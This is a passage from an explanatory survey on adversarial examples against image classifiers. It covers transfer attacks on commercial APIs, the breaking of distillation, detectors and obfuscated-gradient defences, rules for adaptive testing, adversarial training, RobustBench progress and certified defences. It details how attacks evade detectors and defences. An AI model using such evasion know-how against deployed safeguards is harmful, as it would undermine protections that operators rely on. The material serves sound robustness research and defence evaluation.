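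Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using a simple linear model as the substitute. After 800 queries, the error rates on adversarial examples were 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google. These rates overstate the danger to real products because the budget was large (0.3, or about 77 steps out of 255), the images were simple digits, and the researchers had commissioned the target classifiers for their own accounts. They describe the effect of the choice of substitute as limited, but in one test with a budget of 0.4, success rates ranged from 43% to 76% and were lowest for substitutes without the convolutional layers that most image networks use.

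The substitute can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that deep networks and linear models could both serve as substitutes for every type of classifier studied except decision trees.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested how well adversarial examples transferred between five ImageNet networks. Untargeted examples built on one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time, though the changes were fairly large, averaging about 23 steps out of 255. Targeted examples made the second network give the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time. That rate rose to between 11% and 46% when the researchers built each example to fool four networks at once and tried it on the fifth, with changes of about 30 steps.

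They then sent such pictures to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. They had not queried it while building the attack. Of the targeted examples built on several networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the real content, and 18% received labels close to the target, as judged by the researchers. For example, when the target was "stupa", a Buddhist monument, the service gave a picture of a rose hip labels including "Buddha" and "temple".

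It was less clear why separately trained models share these errors. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that they all learn roughly the same linear weights. In their tests on digits, when a deep network and a linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Papernot and colleagues likewise found that the gradients of the substitute and target models were strongly correlated on digits. But on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, which counts against shared weights. In the example they plotted, the boundaries of the correct class lay in similar places, so a large enough step across one network's boundary would often cross another's too. Transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and data, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences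 Competition* (2018).

Keeping a model's parameters secret was no longer much protection. Any service that answers queries gives an attacker the labels needed to train a substitute model, and limits on queries per customer don't help much if the attacker spreads the queries across several accounts. An attacker who has a public model for a similar task may not need queries at all.

Attacks built on a substitute model also worked against defences that left a model with no useful gradient. Papernot and colleagues tested a digit classifier whose training data included adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15. At a budget of 0.3, a direct attack using the classifier's own gradient succeeded 10% of the time, while examples built on a substitute succeeded 39% of the time. The training had made the gradient misleading without removing most of the errors. When the classifier trained on examples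 with a budget of 0.3, both attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time.

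## Defences that failed and the rules for testing them, 2015 to 2020

From 2015 on, researchers proposed many ways to make image classifiers robust, and most of these defences failed soon after publication. Their creators had usually tested them only against existing attacks. The defences then failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for a particular defence.

### Defensive distillation

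Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues designed defensive distillation to make a network's gradient smaller (*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, 2015). They reasoned that a network is easy to attack when its gradient is large, because a small change to the image then has a large effect on the output.

A classifier computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. With z for the scores and T for a constant called the temperature,

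probability of class i = e^(z_i/T) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j/T) over all classes j)

Networks normally use a temperature of 1, and a higher temperature makes their output probabilities more even. Defensive distillation trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The developer sets the temperature back to 1 before using the second network.

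Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that changes a few selected pixels. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10^30.

The gradients had shrunk because the network was producing much larger scores. Training at a temperature of 100 divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times as large. For three classes, it might produce scores of 500, 200 and 100. At a temperature of 100, these become 5, 2 and 1, which give probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the second class is about e^−300, or 10^−130, which the computer rounds to zero because it is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use. The gradients of the probabilities also round to zero, so the attack has no direction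 to follow. But multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so every adversarial example that existed before still works.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the scores again before the softmax step and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In the same month, July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner later found that the defence, though vulnerable to their modified attack, still withstood this method when they rescaled the scores, and they could not explain why.

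### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built a stronger attack, which became a standard test for later defences. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they minimised a sum of two terms, one for the size of the perturbation and one for its failure to produce the target label. The difference is in the second term:

minimise ‖d‖² + c · f(x + d)

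f(x′) = the larger of (highest score of any other class − score of the target class) and −κ

For example, suppose the network gives an image a score of 9 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", and the attacker wants "dog". With κ (kappa) set to 0, f starts at 3 and falls to 0 when the two scores are equal. Raising the "dog" score further doesn't lower f, so the attack then mainly shrinks the perturbation. With κ set to 5, the attack continues until "dog" leads by 5, which gives a larger perturbation and a more confident mistake.

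The function uses scores because probabilities make the two terms hard to balance. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of a loss based on probabilities averaged about 2^−20 near the original image and 2^−1 near the adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger. A value of c large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large later, when the size of the perturbation no longer affects the search. The scores change almost linearly between the two images, so a single c works throughout, and the program finds a good value by repeated trials. The quality of the results differed by a factor of three across the seven versions of f they compared.

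They made versions of the attack for the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm and L0, which counts the pixels changed. All three versions produced the target label on every image tested, with or without distillation. For randomly chosen targets on CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average L2 size of the perturbation from 0.33 to 0.60. Spread evenly over the image, the larger perturbation changes each colour value by about 3 steps out of 255, up from about 1.5, and is still invisible.

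Papernot and colleagues had found that higher temperatures gave more protection. On MNIST, their attack's success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. With the new attack, Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the perturbation needed. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by building high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferring them to the distilled one. Almost all of these examples fooled the distilled network at a κ of 40. A κ of 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks.

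### Ten ways to detect adversarial examples

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved hard, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers. Six worked much less well than their creators believed, even against a Carlini and Wagner attack that took no account of the detector.

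Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector together. When the detector was itself a neural network, as several were, they treated the pair as a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial", which gets the highest score whenever the detector raises an alarm. Any input that receives the target label from this combined classifier has fooled both parts. One detector caught 98% of the adversarial digits made without regard to it, but the combined attack evaded it every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. Of the ten methods, five gave no protection against an attacker with full knowledge, three gave very little, and two helped only on simple images.

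Another detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training images. Adversarial MNIST digits contained much more of the last patterns than real digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always 0 in MNIST because the digits sit in the middle of the frame. An attack that can change any pixel usually changes those too. The detector did not work on CIFAR-10, where real and adversarial images showed no detectable difference, and on MNIST an attacker could evade it by not changing the last patterns.

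The most effective detector classified each image about 30 times, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and rejected it if the answers varied too much. The first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a robust defence. They traced the failure to their objective, which again depended on probabilities and so gave a poor gradient. They replaced it with the average of f over many copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Perturbations on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times as large as before, but were still invisible.

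### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced many of these failures to obfuscated gradients. A defence has obfuscated gradients if it deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. They described three kinds and a way around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with sudden jumps. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying the image. Raising a value from 120 to 121 then has no effect, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the values unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but usually points in a helpful direction. After enough small steps the value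 passes 125, and the classifier receives 130. Athalye and colleagues call the method backward pass differentiable approximation.

Stochastic gradients come from random choices that the defence makes each time it runs, such as resizing the image by a random amount. A perturbation tuned to one random choice may fail on the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices at every step to find a perturbation that works for most of them. The paper that introduced one such defence had dismissed a stronger attack, over more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and counted it as a success only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

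Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a very long calculation, such as a loop that searches for a similar image with a higher naturalness score from a second model. The overall gradient is the product of the slopes at each step, so 100 steps with a slope of 0.5 give a gradient of about 10^−30. The attacker can avoid the problem by searching only among images that the loop would return unchanged, and can then leave the loop out of the calculation.

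Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These were the ones that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Three of the six, all tested at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255, show the size of the drop:

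| Defence | Images | Kind of gradient problem | Accuracy its creators reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recodes each colour value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

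The paper that proposed the first defence in the table also combined it with adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacks generated against it, and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The network had not learned to withstand strong attacks because it had trained against a weak one.

Both defences whose claims survived used adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists only adversarial training and certified defences as withstanding adaptive tests, and describes serious limits to both.

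### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested by their creators with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many published defences would fail, but they did not leave any out after seeing the results. They contacted the creators of all thirteen. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

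Some of the original tests had stopped their attacks too early. One defence combined several networks, trained so that a single perturbation would be unlikely to fool them all. Its creators reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten-step attacks with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% when they tried three times per image. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, which reduced accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats.

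Another defence's published results gave reason to doubt its robustness. Its creators reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The larger budget lets an attacker turn any picture a uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. The creators wrote that accuracy dropped rapidly to near zero as the budget grew and took this as evidence of real robustness, although their figures did not reach zero. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code applied several operations in a row that nearly cancelled out but made the gradient unreliable. They removed the unnecessary steps and used a better objective, and their attack reduced accuracy to below 5%.

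A third defence detected adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and measuring how much the scores changed. It caught existing attacks easily. Attacks that minimise the perturbation stop at the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the classification, and attacks that maximise the loss produce unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a real image from another class and searched for a perturbation that would reproduce that image's scores. The detector's reported detection rate was 71.4%, but it caught 17% of these examples, and none after the team also made the perturbations resistant to noise.

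One of the thirteen defences deliberately made its gradient hard for attackers to use, two years after Athalye and colleagues warned against relying on this. Its network changed its output abruptly in response to tiny changes in the input. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy under attack fell from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

Most of the failed tests had used attacks that were called adaptive but were not properly adapted to the defence. They often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering what needed to change. Tramèr and colleagues beat all thirteen defences with existing techniques, but no single attack would have worked against every one. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

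### Rules for testing a defence

Carlini and colleagues had already set out rules for testing defences in 2019. Researchers should state a threat model, assume white-box access, attack the whole system, including any filters or detectors, and adjust the attack's objective to the defence. They should also publish their code and trained models. The rules also apply to critics. If researchers claim robustness only to L2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attack that uses a larger one doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the defence is of little use.

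In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, but their only purpose was to show that some detectors failed even then. Other researchers later cited the paper as a reason to test against such an attacker, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that he and Wagner regretted not having been clearer.

Several of the checks compare results that can only reasonably come out one way. If they come out the other way, the attack is probably faulty:

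| Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|
| Many small steps fool more images than one large step | The longer search can correct its direction |
| White-box attacks do better than black-box attacks | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| A larger budget gives more successes | It allows every perturbation that the smaller one does |
| With no limit on the change, every attack succeeds | The attacker could replace the whole picture |
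| Random noise finds nothing that the gradient attack misses | Random noise uses no information about the model |

Carlini and colleagues also advised researchers to double the number of attack steps to check that the result no longer changes, and to try at least one attack that uses no gradients. They warned against treating the list as a test to pass, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences did not.

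AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench leaderboard, automates part of this advice. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it with every setting fixed in advance, so a researcher can't weaken the test by choosing too few steps or a bad step size. Two of its four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses. One loss is a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if a defence multiplies all its scores by 100, as distillation did. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, and the fourth uses no gradients.

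Combining attacks helps because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 images, and 20 of those images are the same for both, together they fool it on 40.

AutoAttack appeared within weeks of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues. The two are compatible if AutoAttack serves as a minimum test, although they seem to disagree about whether testing can be automatic. A defence that fails AutoAttack needs no further study, but one that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

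### Why weak tests passed peer review

The person who proposes a defence is usually also the first to attack it. In most machine-learning research, a programming error makes the results worse, so the researcher looks for it. But an error in an attack makes the defence look better, so the researcher has little reason to look for it. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks very often fail only because of a fixable mistake in applying them. They ask researchers to try as hard as they can to break a defence once they finish it, which is difficult after months spent building it.

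The defence that Carlini reduced from 92% to 5% accuracy by changing one character had passed review at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. Its creators had noticed that their own attack raised accuracy, and their paper offered an explanation. The reviewers let this pass, although an attack that raises accuracy is clearly not working. Carlini described the case in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* about four years after AutoAttack's release, so better tools and published rules had not ended the problem. Defences for AI agents later went through the same cycle.

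Reviewers often had no easy way to check a defence themselves. Code for seven of the ten detection methods was not released, even when Carlini and Wagner asked for it. For the ICLR 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. But missing code can't be the whole explanation, because the code for all thirteen defences in the 2020 study was public or available on request. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers on broken defences were partly to blame. Those papers showed only the final, successful attack, so other researchers could copy it but couldn't learn from the failed attempts how to find one themselves.

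Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works. Few reviewers have his experience or can spend two days on one paper, so most judge a defence by the attacks its authors chose to report.

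## Adversarial training and certified defences, 2017 to 2026

Both ICLR 2018 defences that withstood the new attacks used adversarial training. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on examples from their single-step attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained against a stronger attack and stated precisely what the training should achieve. Most later work on robust image classifiers builds on their version.

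### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues looked for parameters that give a low average loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the budget. With θ for the parameters, x for an image, y for its label and d for the perturbation:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ the highest loss(θ, x + d, y) for any d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

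The attacker solves the part in brackets, and the developer solves the minimisation around it. If the result were close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on those images, whatever method the attacker used. Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples gives no such assurance, because the attacker can look for new ones once training has changed the parameters.

Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the many-step attack of Kurakin and colleagues with a random start. "Descent" refers to the negative of the loss, since the attack raises the loss itself, and "projected" refers to the clipping that Kurakin and colleagues also used to keep each value within the budget. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 out of 255. The attack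 first shifts every colour value up or down by a random amount of at most 8, then takes seven steps of size 2. A value of 120 might start at 117 and, if its slope stays positive, reach 127 after five steps. Clipping then holds it at 128 for the last two.

After attacking a small batch of images in this way, the training program adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, then attacks the next batch using the new parameters. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, gives some reason to expect this to work. It implies that, for smooth functions, a parameter change that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack's seven steps only approximate the worst perturbation, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

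The method also depends on PGD finding perturbations close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

### The first results

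"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported that its largest CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45.8% under 20 steps. Adversarial examples built on a separately trained copy of the network were less effective, reducing accuracy to 64.2%. On MNIST digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, adversarial training gave 89.3% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 random starts.

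Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", but wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach". They published their code and invited other researchers to break the networks. RobustBench lists a version of the CIFAR-10 network with 87.14% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.04%, less than 2 points below the original figure.

The success of adversarial training depended on the strength of the attack used and the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the single-step attack at a large budget, the networks learned to recognise the narrow set of examples it produces and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, although ordinary training worked well on them. A boundary that keeps a whole region around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated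 than one that only separates the images.

### The cost of training

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures computation in forward passes, each of which runs an image through the network once. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the gradient. A step of adversarial training with ten steps of PGD takes about 27, or nine times as much. The attack uses 21 of these, two for each PGD step and one to run the original image. The update uses the other six, because the paper's loss compares the network's outputs for the original and attacked images.

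Researchers have tried to avoid most of this computation by returning to a single attack step. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the basic single-step method collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The only better method in the comparison used several attack steps and required several times as much computation.

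### Seven years of RobustBench

Croce and colleagues' leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models that make random choices, and models that run a search for each input. These features often cause obfuscated gradients, and no standard test measures such models reliably.

The table shows how the best RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 rose at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy recorded under any attack.

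| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | A loss that balances clean and robust accuracy | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | 500,000 extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network, also with extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation, also with extra data | 92.23% | 66.56% |
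| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A revised network design, with 50 million generated images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Extra images made the largest difference. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and robust classification seems to need many more examples than ordinary classification. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved for a simple statistical model that the extra examples don't need human labels. In practice they used self-training, in which a classifier trained on the labelled images labels the rest, and improved on the best earlier robust accuracy by over 5 points. Two entries from an October 2020 study, which share a network design, scored 65.87% with extra data and 57.14% without. Among that study's entries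 with extra data, the larger of two networks scored about 3 points more than the smaller.

Generated images later replaced the extra photographs. In 2021, a network trained with 100 million generated images reached 66.10%, almost matching the best model trained with extra real images. Better image generators and larger training sets then raised the record above 70%.

The leading model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which is the figure Bunzel gives. RobustBench also records an adaptive attack that reduced this score to 73.10%. The model is the 2024 record holder with an operation called MeanSparse added after training. Without MeanSparse, the network scores 73.71%, so the apparent gain of 1.6 points came from a weakness in the test. MeanSparse also appeared to raise the 71.07% model to 72.08%, until an adaptive attack reduced that score to 68.94%. Both adaptive attacks used the approximate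 gradients that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018.

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between the 2018 entry and October 2020, and by about 8 points over the next four years. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. That may partly reflect a loss of interest, since many researchers had moved to language models. Work on smaller networks has continued. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports a gain of 4.99% for a small network under a combination of attacks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

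### How far larger models and more data could go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks to find out whether scale alone could solve the problem. They fitted the results with a formula of the kind that developers use to plan the training of language models:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other quantities come from fitting the formula to the experiments. As the network and the training set grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

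The formula showed that the previous record-holding network, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%, was too large for its training set. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters and more training images reached 71.59%. With more computation, the same approach set the record of 73.71%.

The forecast was that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited generated images of perfect quality. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record model took just over 10^21, so the forecast extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion, and its exact figures are very uncertain. It also assumes current training methods. But scaling alone would be impractical even if the compute estimate were several orders of magnitude too high.

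To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the altered images and then the originals, and were on average 25% less accurate on the altered ones. If people classified the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

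They judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original class. An image counted as valid if two of four raters, one of them the language model GPT-4, labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

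On these small images, a change within the usual budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to alter what the picture shows, and with it the correct label. The budget rests on the assumption that this never happens. That looked safe when attacks targeted ordinary networks, which fail under changes that leave the picture looking the same, but an attack on a robust network may have to change what the picture shows. A score of 100% is therefore probably impossible at this budget, and undesirable. The human figure is rough, because it comes from three raters who knew the project, and probably too high, because nobody designed the attacks to fool people. Even after the correction, the best model is about 17 points below the human estimate.

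### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. A version of their example has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the class 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has 900 weak features, each equal to 0.1 times the class plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all 900 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/30, so the sign of the average gives the correct class 99.9% of the time.

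An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can shift the average from +0.1 to −0.1, making a classifier that relies on the average wrong 99.9% of the time. Reversing the strong feature would take a change of 2, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

A classifier that combines the features has the same problem. After the attack, most inputs of class +1 have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average about −0.1. The 10% of unattacked −1 inputs whose strong feature is wrong look exactly the same. To get well above 90% clean accuracy, a classifier has to label such inputs −1, so it mislabels the attacked +1 inputs. In this example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 9% robust accuracy.

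*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack doesn't produce valid adversarial examples. If the attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is already wrong, every feature points to the other class, and the original label may no longer be right. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the example doesn't describe real image collections. Images of different classes in the standard test sets are far enough apart that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust, so the conflict comes from current training methods. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found complicate this argument, because the space between two well-separated photographs can contain pictures that people would label differently. However, these images made up only about 7% of the test set, so they explain only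 some of the failures.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) attributes part of the conflict to a network's last layer, which usually multiplies the features from earlier layers by a set of weights for each class. The layer can therefore pick up subtle differences between classes, but also subtle perturbations. Choosing the class whose average features are nearest to the input's is less sensitive to both.

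Bunzel measured the loss of clean accuracy for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table gives the average loss in percentage points for each benchmark (CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes).

| Images and budget | Compared with the best ordinary model | Compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
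| ImageNet, L-infinity limit of 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 |

Comparing models of similar design better measures how much adversarial training reduces performance, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer designs. The comparison is still approximate, since Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the models.

On CIFAR-10 the loss in clean accuracy has become smaller. Between the 2018 entry and the 2024 record, clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 30, which suggests that improving one doesn't always require sacrificing the other. The record model's clean accuracy of 93.68% is less than 2 points below the 95.34% that Bunzel uses for ordinary networks of similar design. But the record model was trained on 300 million generated images, which might have improved the ordinary networks as well.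 On CIFAR-100 the most robust model's clean accuracy is still about 20 points below that of a comparable ordinary model.

Training a model to resist small perturbations can also reduce its accuracy on images altered in other ways. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model had 74.4% accuracy, and the three adversarially trained models had between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the 15 or so kinds of blur, noise and weather in such tests.

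### Proofs by bound propagation

Some certified defences determine exactly whether any perturbation within the allowed size can change a network's classification of an image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no one had made these defences work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

Bound propagation is faster because it only approximates the range of values that each part of the network can take, working one layer at a time. The computed range may be wider than the true range, but it always includes every possible value. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If a unit in the next layer doubles this value and subtracts 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Continuing through all the layers gives a range for the score of each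 class. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the answer is certain to remain "cat".

The ranges computed by bound propagation are often too wide. If two units copy the same pixel and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0. But the simplest form of the method treats the copies as independent, so it allows any result from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify an image that is safe.

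Developers can train a network so that its ranges stay narrow, but this greatly reduces accuracy. RobustBench lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, about the same as the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network.

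### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a certificate without analysing the inside of the network. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g by a vote. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each colour value changes by an independent random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). Other researchers had already proved guarantees for this method, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest one possible:

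R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability that f gives the top class to a noisy copy, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. No perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change g's answer. If nothing else is known about the other classes, p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes

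R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f classifies at least 90% of the noisy copies as "cat". The radius is then 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With at least 99%, the radius would be 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof considers whichever classifier would be easiest to fool among all those that label 90% of the original cloud of noisy copies "cat". A perturbation moves the centre of the cloud, and g keeps its answer as long as more than half of the moved cloud still gets the label "cat". The classifier that is easiest to fool has a flat boundary at a right angle to the perturbation, 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. If the attacker moves the centre 0.3 towards this boundary, 0.34 remains, which is 0.68 standard deviations, and f still labels 75% of the copies "cat". If the centre moves 0.64, the vote is tied.

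The argument assumes nothing about f, so f can be a network of any size. This radius is also the largest anyone can prove from the two probabilities alone, because the worst classifier with those probabilities would fail just beyond it.

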